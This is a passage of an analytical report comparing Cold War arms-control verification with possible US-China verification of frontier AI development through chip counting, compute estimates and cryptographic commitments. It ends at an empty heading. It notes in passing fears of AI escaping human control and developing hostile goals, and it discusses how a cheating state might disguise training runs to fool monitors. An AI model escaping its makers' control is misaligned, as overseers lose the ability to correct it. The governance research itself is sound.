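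The material in civil plants was still strategic, because these plants can produce plutonium for a bomb. In West Germany, which had no defence exemption, the inspectors were watching an industry that might have supplied a weapons programme. France accepted visits to its civil plants partly to get this oversight of West Germany's, and it gave up no warheads, test sites or military plutonium in return.

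## What did the accepted inspections have in common, and did it matter who inspected?

Euratom's inspectors worked for an institution that France and Britain helped govern, while the inspectors at Votkinsk worked for the United States, which the missiles they measured would threaten. *AMC Data*, a database of arms control agreements from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden, allows a wider comparison. In April 2026, more than 20 teams spent two days looking for patterns in it.

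*Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) examined 99 verification mechanisms from 1959 to 2015. A mechanism is one kind of check in an agreement, so a single treaty can supply several. In two-party agreements, the parties' own inspectors carried out 58 of 61 mechanisms, or 95 percent. In agreements with more members, they carried out about half, and international bodies, some of which existed before the treaty, carried out the rest. International bodies held 9 of the 13 roles in challenge inspections, although they ran only 21 percent of all the mechanisms.

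The number of treaty members partly explains the 95 percent. Two governments can easily inspect each other, but a treaty with 100 members has 4,950 pairs of governments. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, give this as one reason for a common secretariat.

Chennery and colleagues interpret the figure for challenge inspections as a sign that an institution's credibility matters most when inspectors are looking for a violation. That may be true, but large treaties also tend to ban a whole class of weapon, so inspectors need to search for hidden stocks no matter who they work for. Thirteen cases are too few to separate the two explanations. A role recorded in the database is also only a formal right, which governments may never use.

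### Strengths of each kind of inspector

Inspectors sent by a treaty party bring their own government's knowledge. In Defense One (2020), supporters of on-site inspection who had experience with it described well-trained teams fully supported by national intelligence. They added that inspectors gave the two sides a constant channel of communication and could disprove worst-case estimates of the other side's forces.

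International secretariats depend on governments for much of their intelligence, and Acton (2014) warns in *International Verification and Intelligence* that sharing it carries risks. But they can work on a much larger scale than party inspectors. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year in more than 1,300 facilities. They also find that international bodies use remote monitoring, such as cameras that run continuously, at eight or nine times the rate of party inspectors. But the OPCW regularly loses experienced staff because it limits service to seven years.

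Party inspectors also tend to examine particular items closely, while international inspectors get broader access to whole areas, according to Chennery and colleagues. START inspectors counting warheads, for example, examined a single missile. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) describes how the IAEA could go anywhere at any time in South Africa in the 1990s to reconstruct the history of a nuclear weapons program that the country had already dismantled. South Africa had no remaining arsenal to protect, and no great power has accepted anything similar.

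Neutrality helps most when other countries have to believe the result. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that a government finds it harder to dismiss a secretariat's findings as politically motivated. A government can still try, and *Defending Weapons Inspections from the Effects of Disinformation* describes a campaign to shield Syria from accountability for its repeated use of chemical weapons. Neutrality matters less in a two-party treaty, because each government mainly needs to satisfy itself.

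Showing a nuclear warhead to a rival can be safer than showing it to a neutral inspector. Russian inspectors would learn little from an American warhead about how to build a basic bomb, since Russia has thousands of its own. But the IAEA employs people from countries without nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the nuclear powers from helping those countries get them.

These differences fit the great-power cases. Rivals' inspectors examined missiles staying in service, while international inspectors checked civil nuclear plants and chemical weapons awaiting destruction. One project tried to extend IAEA inspections to plutonium still in the shape of warhead parts.

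### Measuring plutonium without seeing it

The United States, Russia and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative in 1996. Both countries had plutonium from weapons they no longer needed and wanted to place it under permanent IAEA inspection. Their existing voluntary agreements with the agency allowed them to withdraw material from inspection whenever they liked.

Much of the plutonium was still in secret shapes, and converting it all to ordinary metal or powder could take decades. Thomas Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the project, explains in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (Shea, 2001) that normal safeguards would not work. His colleagues considered every measurement method the agency might use and concluded that each could reveal weapon secrets to anyone who saw the raw readings.

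They therefore designed an information barrier, a system that takes sensitive measurements but shows inspectors only whether an object passes or fails. *Verification Is Possible* (Mayhew, 2021) describes a prototype that was essentially a large box with coloured lights. It worked in these steps.

1. The host puts a closed container into the box. Inspectors never see the contents.
2. A detector records the energies of the gamma rays coming from the container, which differ from one form of plutonium to another. A computer inside the box uses them to decide whether plutonium is present.
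3. The computer checks whether there is at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240, as there is in Russian and American weapons.
4. Another detector counts neutrons. The computer combines this count with the gamma-ray reading to calculate the mass of the plutonium, and compares it with a minimum that the parties have agreed for that site.
5. For each of the three tests, the inspectors see a green light or a red one. If anyone opens the box, it shuts down.

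Suppose a container holds four kilograms of plutonium and the agreed minimum is two (both figures are invented). Inspectors who see three green lights learn that the container holds more than two kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium, but not how much more or in what shape. If the test instead required between 3.9 and 4.1 kilograms, a green light would reveal nearly the exact amount in the component. Mayhew and colleagues describe this as a general problem with such tests, because a narrow range reveals too much and a wide one makes it easier to cheat with other radioactive material.

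The parties also had to decide how much cheating they needed to be able to catch. According to Shea's *The Trilateral Initiative*, they assumed that losing about 1 percent of the monitored stock could matter strategically. At a store the size of Mayak, with about 3,000 shafts, that would be 30 shafts. Inspectors would have to check roughly 285 shafts at random to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the 30.

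The parties chose not to use the scheme to establish that the plutonium came from warheads, because that would have raised much greater security concerns. Like the inspections planned at Mayak, the scheme therefore could not have confirmed that anyone had taken a warhead apart.

### Why the box stayed in the laboratory

The information barrier protected the host, but inspectors had to trust lights connected to readings they could not see. Shea expected each country to insist on building the equipment used on its own soil, so that its security officials could be sure it leaked nothing. But the country could then build equipment that always showed green. The IAEA planned to test all the equipment with plutonium samples, some of which should pass and some fail. That would expose equipment that always showed green, though perhaps not equipment with a hidden switch.

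If the IAEA supplied the equipment instead, the host would examine it using secret methods, and might then reject it without giving a reason or never return it. The three parties agreed in principle to design, build and test everything together, but the project ended before they could. They also had not settled the cost or decided when plutonium would be so hard to recover that inspections could stop.

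By November 2001, Russia and the United States were close to accepting a model agreement. But their new presidents, Vladimir Putin and George W. Bush, were less interested than their predecessors. A separate agreement in 2000, under which each country would dispose of 34 tonnes of plutonium, had also drawn attention away. In 2002 the parties declared that the project had completed its work and left the two governments to negotiate agreements with the IAEA. Shea later wrote that the new administrations chose to "call it a success, and walk away". According to VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014), the governments never held those negotiations.

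Technical problems probably did not stop the project. Its final report found none that would prevent the IAEA from doing the job. That finding was too generous, since a year earlier Shea had called authentication (proving that the equipment could be trusted) the agency's greatest challenge. But neither government revived the project even after American and Russian scientists had improved the prototype and, by 2010, demonstrated it to the satisfaction of Russian security officials. Cost is not a convincing explanation either. One unofficial estimate put the inspections at $10 million a year, when the United States expected to spend $6.6 billion on disposing of its plutonium.

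The demonstrations also reassured the host more than they reassured the inspectors, because the IAEA would still have had to establish that it could trust the lights.

### Which treaties were the most intrusive?

Another Uppsala team tried to measure how thorough each treaty's verification was. Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, gave agreements a score from 0 to 100, based on six things:

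- the number of verification mechanisms
- how deep the inspectors' access went
- whether inspections happened automatically or a government could delay or refuse them
- how many phases of a weapon's life the checks covered
- whether the inspectors were independent of the parties
- whether the treaty had provisions on national technical means

The team gave the most weight to the number of mechanisms and the depth of access (2.0 each), followed by automatic inspections and the phases covered (1.5 each).

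| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I | 58.69 |
| New START | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty | 53.74 |
| Iran nuclear deal of 2015 | 48.82 |
| Open Skies Treaty | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.82 |

Treaties on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but with many exceptions. For example, the treaty on germ weapons, which are as dangerous as almost anything in the table, has no inspections. Wan and colleagues conclude that danger matters less than what they call political symmetry. The United States and the Soviet Union had equal reason to demand strict verification from each other and equal power to insist on it.

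That is a reasonable description of the top three treaties, but the scores don't prove it. None of the six measures covers symmetry, so the team inferred the explanation from the ranking. The Iran deal, in fourth place, contradicts it because inspectors went into Iran but not into the countries on the other side. The top three also involve the same two rivals, which makes them closer to one case than three.

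The scores are less precise than they look. START I and New START are less than two points apart, and users can change the order by adjusting the weights in the team's online tool. The scores also measure what a treaty allows, not what happens under it. New START would have kept its score of 56.84 after 2020, even though inspections had stopped. The Chemical Weapons Convention is not among the top four, although it is the only great-power agreement that lets a government demand a visit to any site.

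### Six conditions, case by case

The table compares the five arrangements that great powers accepted with two that failed, because a condition also present in the failures can't be enough to produce agreement.

| Case | Reciprocity | Parity | Shared danger | Countable object | Protected secrets | Domestic support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euratom | Partial: France and Britain exempted defence | No | No: worry about a West German bomb | Grams of nuclear material | Military sites closed | Yes |
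| INF Treaty | Yes | In long-range weapons | Yes | Missiles and launchers | Warheads and unlisted sites closed | Yes, once American agencies had won limits |
| START I and New START | Yes | Yes | Yes | Missiles, launchers and warheads on missiles | Covers over warheads | Yes, at signing |
| Cooperative Threat Reduction | No: American money instead | In weapons, not in wealth | Yes: theft | Missiles, submarines and containers | Warhead plants closed | Divided among Russian agencies |
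| Chemical Weapons Convention | Yes, but weakened by an American veto | Roughly, in stockpiles | Little sign of it as a cause | Declared shells and tonnes of agent | Managed access | Yes, with conditions |
| *Failed:* full test ban, 1963 | Offered | No | Yes | No: unexplained tremors | Offered, not believed | Strong American opposition |
| *Failed:* biological protocol, 2001 | Offered | Unclear | Yes, after the anthrax letters | No: microbes multiply | Partly: hosts controlled much of the access | No |

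The condition with the clearest evidence is protection for secrets. Every government that accepted inspections kept inspectors away from what it most wanted to hide, by closing sites, covering equipment or restricting what inspectors could measure. But the failures of 1963 and 2001 show that promising protection was not enough. The host also has to believe that the protection will hold, and practice inspections helped build that confidence.

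All five accepted cases also gave inspectors something to count. Mayhew and colleagues explain that nuclear treaties counted missiles, submarines and bombers because a stored warhead could not be used in a surprise attack. It also helped that missiles are much larger than warheads. A treaty limiting all warheads would need more intrusive inspections. The partial exception is the challenge inspection for chemical weapons, in which inspectors look for something that may not be there.

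All the accepted inspections had domestic support, but an agreement without enough support to take effect would not be on the list of successes. How governments won that support is more informative. They usually narrowed the inspections or added exceptions for the institutions that objected.

The other three conditions all have exceptions. Cooperative Threat Reduction lacked reciprocity, and Euratom lacked both parity and a shared fear of catastrophe. Reciprocity and shared fear were both present in 1963, yet the talks on inspection failed. Still, reciprocity looks close to essential when rivals inspect each other's weapons and the owners intend to keep them. Both nuclear treaties that allowed such inspections were reciprocal, and the one-sided access in Russia lasted only as long as Russia needed aid.

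In all the successful cases, each government had a strong reason of its own to want the agreement, a factor the table omits. Few governments have accepted inspectors simply to reassure someone else. France wanted help with civil nuclear power and some oversight of West Germany. Moscow wanted the Pershing II missiles removed, and Russia later needed money. American chemical companies wanted to keep their export markets.

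Five cases can't establish which conditions are necessary. The United States and Moscow took part in the same four, all of which they began between 1987 and 1993. Parity, warmer relations and new Soviet leaders arrived together, so we can't separate their effects by comparing the cases. The cases also influenced each other. The Arms Control Association's *Deter and Downsize* argues that decades of experience with managed access allowed both sides to accept procedures in New START that they would probably have refused during the Cold War. If so, parity alone would not have been enough for New START, because the two governments also needed the practice they had gained under INF and START I.

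### Does political upheaval make agreement easier?

Vaynman (2026) argues in *Enemies in Agreement* that arms control agreements become more likely when a change of leadership or public unrest in a rival country makes a government less certain about that rival. She counts about 225 such agreements since 1713, only slightly more than the number of wars between states.

Suppose Washington is 90 percent sure that Moscow would cheat on any deal. It sees little point in negotiating, because inspectors would cost money, expose American secrets, and probably only confirm what it already believed. If a new Soviet leader lowers that figure to 50 percent, a deal becomes worth trying, but the danger of cheating is still high enough that Washington will want inspectors. Vaynman calls this path "risking". She calls it "hedging" when governments that already trust each other develop new doubts and replace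 an informal understanding with a written agreement, usually with little monitoring.

The INF Treaty is her main example. On 10 September 1987, Reagan's advisers met with him and argued about verification and whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. Soviet officials had similar doubts. A paper from December 1986 described Reagan as weakened by the Iran-Contra scandal and by losses in the midterm elections. Vaynman thinks these doubts probably made the treaty possible. Vaynman (2014) tested an earlier version of the argument on agreements between adversaries from 1816 to 2007 and found that leadership changes and unrest both made an agreement more likely, after allowing for other causes.

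Her theory explains the timing better than parity does. The Soviet Union had parity for 15 years before it admitted inspectors to its missile bases, but it agreed to do so within three years of Gorbachev taking power. START I and the first American aid to Russia also came during great upheaval in Moscow.

Other changes of leader had no such effect, or the opposite one. Andropov took over in 1982 and Konstantin Chernenko in 1984, and neither reached an agreement on inspection. In 2001 and 2002, new governments in Washington and Moscow abandoned the Trilateral Initiative, and the Bush administration rejected the biological protocol. These examples do not refute Vaynman, who claims only that upheaval helps on average, but they suggest that what new leaders want matters at least as much as the uncertainty they create.

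Upheaval also explains the timing of negotiations better than the amount of access rivals accept. Washington still doubted Soviet intentions in August 1987, when it narrowed its inspection demands, largely to protect its own secrets. Vaynman, who also helped develop the theory of the transparency-security trade-off, recognizes this limit. She quotes Shultz telling colleagues in February 1988, as they planned the next treaty, that they would have to weigh the intrusiveness of inspections against the effect on American security.

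## Do the United States and China have the parity and shared fear that the Cold War powers had?

When the Soviet Union admitted inspectors to its missile bases, its long-range arsenal had matched the American one for about 15 years, and each government knew roughly what the other had. At the end of 2026, American AI companies are still ahead of Chinese ones, but estimates of their lead vary widely.

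### Three percent or eight months

One measure of the gap is how long ago the best American models could do what the best Chinese models do now. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates this with an index that combines many tests. CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre for AI, made a similar estimate for one Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, gives smaller figures from Stanford University's AI Index, analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence and Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University. More recently, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could widen.

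| Estimate | Date | Basis | Chinese lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to 2025 | Index of many tests | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Stanford | March 2026 | Scores of the top models | 2.7 percent |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro on a set of tests | About 8 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | September 2026 | Scores of the top models | About 3 percent |
| Zhang Yaqin | October 2026 | His own judgment | 2 to 3 months |
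| Ahmed | November 2026 | Forecast | Up to 9 months |

The gap between American and Chinese AI models can be measured in percent or in months. On Epoch AI's index, China's DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 in December 2025, about 5 percent below the 152.0 scored by OpenAI's GPT-5.2. DeepSeek was also more than seven months behind, because OpenAI's older o3 model had scored 146.8 in April. Estimates of the percentage vary by source. Stanford put the gap at 2.7 percent in March, while Bloomberg Intelligence still put it at 9 percent in May.

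A follower's lag in months can shrink because the leader is improving faster, even if the gap in capability stays the same. Epoch AI found that in the first months of 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed ones by four months, or 8 points on the index. In December, DeepSeek trailed by about as many points but nearly twice as many months. One model is weak evidence, but faster improvement by the leaders may be the main reason the lag shortened.

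The result also depends on the task. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. It beat the leading Anthropic and OpenAI models in a test of building web pages, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). On Moonshot's own choice of 35 tests, it beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, as scaling01 (2026) notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

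Kimi K3 did much worse at hacking. CAISI (2026) and Britain's AI Security Institute tested it on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network. On average, it reached step 17, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In another test, models tried to exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The best American models gained full control in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did. A government worried about its security would care more about these results than about web pages.

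Part of the explanation may be distillation, or training a model on a better model's answers. A distilled model may do well on familiar tasks but struggle with harder ones. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, and that the hacking results lend the accusation some support.

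### Chips, researchers and users

The American lead in compute is much larger than the lead in test scores. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies Minimax and Zhipu combined. That ratio probably overstates the gap between the countries, because China's largest technology companies have far more compute than those two.

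Yet more compute doesn't bring a proportionate lead in capability. Epoch AI's rough estimates imply that xAI used about 33 times as much compute to train Grok 4 as Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max. Qwen3-Max came out 11 weeks later and scored only two points lower. A follower can learn from what the leader has tried and may copy some of it.

American policy on chips has changed direction more than once. In December 2025 Trump announced that he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, a decision that Jake Sullivan, a former national security adviser, called "nuts". Washington then tightened its limits on advanced chips just before the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Even an accurate count of each country's chips would not be enough to compare their AI capabilities. Yu Xiaohui, a former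 head of a Chinese government research academy, told China Daily that Chinese chips often run on different software systems, so developers lose time adapting their models to each one.

China does better on research and use. According to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026), Stanford credited China with 41 percent of the top AI papers, while the United States led 50 to 30 in new models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) describes how Chinese companies give away their models or sell access cheaply, so more people use and improve them. By March, developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models.

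The two governments may also want different things from AI. An editor's introduction to Di's *China's AI Strategy* contrasts the American pursuit of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, with a Chinese leadership that seems to prefer practical uses. A Chinese official who judges progress by how many factories use AI could therefore see parity even if an American official sees a clear lead. Military use is even harder to compare because neither government publishes how much its forces depend on AI.

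All these estimates also leave out models that companies have not released. CAISI, for example, compares only public ones. A company can use a stronger model internally for months before selling it, or never sell it. If the public lag is eight months and either side might have an unreleased model four months ahead of its public ones, the real lag could be anywhere from four to 12 months. Before Kimi K3 appeared, American officials had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, but that single release put those estimates in doubt.

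### Why missiles were easier to compare

Satellites could count missile silos, and the counts stayed roughly right for years. A country with 1,400 warheads could still destroy one with 1,550, so neither side had to match the other exactly to feel safe. Soviet officials later argued that this rough equality had made inspection safe for them.

AI has no equivalent of the missile silo, which each side could count. The same chips can train a weak model or a strong one, and a finished model is a file that a thief could copy. It is also unclear how far behind a country could fall and still survive. Daley notes that some nuclear agreements rested partly on each side accepting its vulnerability to the other. If the winner of an AI race could gain a lasting monopoly, the two governments would have no such basis for restraint.

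### If a lead could become decisive

Some argue that an AI lead could become decisive because AI can be used to do AI research. A company with the best model can use it to build the next one sooner. Its rivals improve too, but with weaker tools, so the gap in capability widens even if the lag in months stays the same. If progress doubles in speed, an eight-month lag means twice the difference in what the models can do. At some point the leader might be able to break into the other side's computers at will or design weapons that the other side can't counter.

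The blogger jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". In the United States, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) warned that if China gained a decisive advantage, American economic and military dominance would "evaporate".

A leader who believes this has good reason to refuse inspectors, who might reveal how the leader got ahead or warn the rival in time to catch up or interfere. The follower also has reason to refuse. Daley notes that monitors checking how a country uses its chips could learn how quickly it can mobilize compute and where its bottlenecks are. For China, that would show Washington which parts of the Chinese supply chain to target with export controls. Khrushchev hid how few missiles he had for a similar reason.

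The record so far gives only limited support to the idea of a decisive lead. Every model at the top of Epoch AI's index from 2023 to 2025 was American, and Chinese companies stayed within 14 months of the lead. But those years are a poor guide to what happens when AI does most of the research, because it did much less of it then.

American leaders have not acted consistently on the idea either. If they were convinced that a few months' lead would decide everything, they would hardly have agreed to sell H200 chips to China. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* defended the sales by arguing that AI progress had levelled off. Progress since then has made that premise outdated, which weakens the case for the sales and makes the fear of a decisive lead more understandable.

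### The value of a warning

Daley describes how some openness could still suit both sides if neither government can be certain that a temporary lead would last. Each might accept limited monitoring in return for advance notice of what the other is building. This bargain would be weaker than a limit on AI, because both could keep developing it. Daley assumes the two governments share this interest and does not try to prove it. He also accepts that a leader who expected a decisive and lasting advantage would have no incentive to take part.

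The bargain also depends on who expects to be first, as a simple inequality, which Daley does not use, can show. Let $p$ be a government's estimate of its own chance of reaching some dangerous new capability first. Let $C$ be what it would gain by keeping that secret, and $W$ what a warning would save it if the rival got there first. Exchanging warnings is then worthwhile if

$$(1-p)\,W > p\,C$$

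A government that gives itself a 60 percent chance of coming first should accept verification if a warning is worth more than one and a half times as much as secrecy. At 90 percent, the warning must be worth more than nine times as much. The rival, with a 10 percent chance, should accept if a warning is worth more than a ninth as much as secrecy. Whether a bargain is possible therefore depends largely on how confident the leader is, and most current estimates put the United States in the lead.

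Surprises such as Kimi K3 should make Washington less confident. Some American strategists already recommend preparing for both outcomes. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarizes a RAND paper that advises the United States to secure its advantage on the way to superintelligence and also build technology to verify possible agreements. RAND is a research institute, and its advice is not government policy.

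Beijing's interest in a warning is uncertain for a different reason. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies expect models to match people but not to far surpass them. If China's leaders think so too, they may see little need for a warning, though they would also have less to fear from giving one.

### One dialogue, two names

Trump and Xi's September 2026 summit in Washington ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). But the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents.

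ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' official texts, which include a promise to exchange views on "risks and benefits" without naming any risks. The American text calls the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and the Chinese text calls them an "AI Dialogue". Trump dislikes the term AI and uses "super intelligence" for all of it, so the American wording is not a sign that he fears machines smarter than people. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use his term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but Beijing did not use it.

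By 12 November the two sides were still developing the channel. They also planned to share good practice in testing advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). That plan comes closest to cooperation on verification, but each government would choose what to share.

A week later in Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi wanted AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that both leaders wanted humans always to be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans,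 Bessent says* (2026).

China's record of the meeting is short and adds little. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, a week after Bessent's interview, neither side had explained how the military understanding would work. Even if both sides keep to it, it would not limit how powerful AI becomes, because it concerns who makes decisions in war.

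### Afraid of AI, or of each other?

The strongest official warning came from China, where *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on an "intelligence explosion" four days before Trump spoke of guardrails. The essay warned that AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

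Soviet military planners who privately concluded that nobody could win a nuclear war were not free to publish that view, so it matters that a Chinese party journal printed this essay. But some readers thought it expressed the journal's opinion rather than a change of policy, and the essay contained no call to slow AI down.

Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), a Manila Times report on the September summit. But he has also said of superintelligence that "it may be too super". Xi speaks more cautiously, but "human control" can mean preventing AI from escaping its makers, which is a danger both countries share, or simply keeping it under the Party's authority, which is a concern of the Chinese state.

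Both governments have acted more on their fear of each other than on fear of losing control of AI. BNN Bloomberg's *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) describes them as racing to build stronger models even as they voice concern about the technology. Fear of losing control of AI would give them a reason to show each other their work, but fear that the rival will win encourages secrecy. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union became more willing to admit inspectors as its fear of an American attack faded. Trump and Xi have made no joint statement about AI like the one Reagan and Gorbachev made about nuclear war in 1985, and the United States still openly seeks to stay ahead.

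As of early December 2026, neither government has publicly offered to let the other inspect its AI companies, data centres or chips, and neither has accepted such an inspection. CAISI's tests of Chinese models are closer to national technical means, because the Americans can study them without entering China once Chinese companies have put them on the market. The incident channel depends on each government choosing to report its own accidents. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in June 1963, and the next month Khrushchev refused even one inspection.

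## Could inspectors check frontier AI without learning its secrets?

Neither the United States nor China has offered the other access to its AI companies, but researchers have worked out in some detail what inspectors might do. Most proposals start with compute, because inspectors can't count ideas or software. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips working together in buildings that use a great deal of power. Under an agreement, inspectors could therefore count the chips, the data centres that house them, or the training runs that companies declare in advance, or they could measure the electricity the chips use.

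The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) believes powerful AI built under current conditions would most likely kill everyone. Its *Summary*, published in March 2026, condenses a longer paper on how countries could check each other's AI development. The *Summary* recommends tracking chips rather than buildings, because many data centres train no AI and the chip supply chain is easier to secure.

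### One declared data centre

Daley's example treaty, in which the United States and China declare every training run above an agreed size, shows what inspectors would need to find out. The size of a run, in arithmetic operations, is roughly

$$C = N \times p \times u \times t$$

Here $N$ is the number of chips, $p$ is the most operations each chip can do per second, $u$ is the share of that maximum the chips reach, and $t$ is the time in seconds.

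Suppose, with invented figures, that the threshold is $10^{26}$ operations and a company says a run at one of its declared sites falls below it. The site has 20,000 chips, each capable of $10^{15}$ operations per second, and the run lasts 90 days. If the chips average 40 percent of their maximum speed, the run takes about $6.2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, which is below the threshold. At 65 percent, it is just over. Inspectors can count the chips and the days, but they also need to know $u$, the fraction of maximum speed the chips achieve. The company has reason to hide that figure because it shows how efficiently its engineers use their machines.

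Other measurements have the same drawback.

| What inspectors must establish | What they could check | What else they might learn | A narrower check |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many chips the site has, and of what type | Racks and serial numbers | What the country can buy or make despite export controls | Seals and cameras on racks already counted |
| Whether the chips can work as one machine | Cables and network equipment | How the company designs its clusters | A sealed device that caps traffic between groups of chips |
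| How hard and how long the chips worked | Power use and activity logs | Efficiency, breakdowns and the training schedule | A delayed report that the total stayed under the threshold |
| Whether the logs are true | Re-running some of the logged work | Code, training data and the model itself | Re-running it on a computer both sides trust |
| Whether another site did part of the run | Satellite images, chip sales and network traffic | Customers, including military and intelligence agencies | Matching the records inside a joint secretariat |

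Inspectors might need to re-run only a small sample of the logs. Suppose the logs are divided into 10,000 pieces, and the company has falsified 500 of them to hide a run. If inspectors re-ran 60 pieces at random, they would have about a 95 percent chance of picking at least one false piece. But they couldn't detect work on chips the company never declared this way, so they would still need to know where the country's chips are.

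MIRI also suggests letting inspectors watch sample work so they can learn which patterns of power use and network traffic are innocent, and then monitor the site from outside. But a company could disguise training to fit an innocent pattern, and MIRI concedes that indirect methods like this are hard to protect against a determined cheat.

### How to show less

The most thorough technical plan is in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, a team centred on the University of Oxford. They conclude that countries could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could within a few years if they made a serious effort. They deliberately assumed difficult conditions: that companies could spread a training run over many small sites with little loss of efficiency, that training methods might improve quickly, and that a treaty might have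 to cover even secret military uses.

Their plan relies on cryptographic commitments. A commitment is a short string of characters computed from a piece of data. Nobody can work out the data from the string, but if the owner later produces the data, anyone can recompute the string and see whether it matches. An inspection would work like this:

1. While the declared data centre is running, its equipment produces commitments for the code, data and models it uses.
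2. The other country receives the strings, which reveal nothing about the contents.
3. Later, the company sends the real data in encrypted form to a neutral data centre, which both countries have built and guard together. Neither can read the data there.
4. Computers in the neutral centre check that the data matches the earlier strings, then test whether the work broke any rules.
5. Both countries receive the result and nothing else.

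This resembles the box of coloured lights that American, Russian and IAEA scientists designed for plutonium, and it has the same problem, which is that each country must trust equipment it cannot see inside while the equipment is in use. Harack and colleagues consider producing the commitments either with security features that some leading AI chips already have or with new devices in the network cables that carry data between chips.

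The first is quicker to set up, but MIRI warns that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced government. For example, someone who extracted a chip's secret key could make it report a false location. Designing better chips would take years and might require help from Nvidia and Huawei. Nobody can check the full structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so a country could not rule out that its rival had hidden something inside.

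The network devices are more promising because they can be much simpler. Both countries could inspect them closely or make them together in an older factory, perhaps after only several months of focused work. Harack and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how difficult or expensive it would be to install them on a large scale. They also list the security of the neutral data centre as a problem for further research. This is a serious gap because the centre would hold some of the most valuable secrets of both countries' AI industries, and one break-in could do more damage than years of ordinary inspections.

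Countries could begin counting chips without waiting for any of this. According to MIRI, inspectors could visit data centres, look for signs of tampering and set up cameras almost immediately. But the checks that are ready now would also put foreign inspectors closest to the machines.

### Two tests of a dual-use technology

Daley draws on work by Vaynman and the political scientist Tristan Volpe, who propose two tests of how easily states can limit a technology. The first is whether outsiders can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. If they can't, a treaty needs more inspection. The second is how deeply the technology is integrated into other military and economic activity. The more uses it has, the more unrelated secrets an inspector may see.

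| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognize** | Missiles in silos: the best prospects for agreement | Warships: countries can mostly watch from outside |
| **Military use hard to recognize** | Nuclear material: inspections are intrusive but tolerable | Cyber weapons and drones: usually no agreement |

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the same category as cyber weapons and drones. The same chips can train a medical model or a tool for breaking into computers, and the difference is hidden in the software. AI is also spreading through offices, factories and armed forces, so an inspector checking one use could learn about many others. Vaynman and Volpe suggest governments would do better to agree on how they behave than on what they may build. But a violation may then be discovered only after it has done harm. Some behaviour is also hard to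 see from outside, including whether a human really made a military decision, the subject of the understanding Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen.

Their conclusion is too pessimistic for a limit on training compute. Such a limit applies to every large run, whatever its purpose, so inspectors don't need to tell a military model from a civilian one. Daley places large training clusters somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology, because they are big industrial sites that draw a lot of power but may serve businesses, spies and soldiers at once. The second test still has to be passed, but governments could make that easier by keeping AI data centres away from other sensitive equipment, such as advanced military hardware, as Harack and colleagues advise. This would be cheapest for sites they haven't built yet.

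### Why better monitoring could make agreement harder

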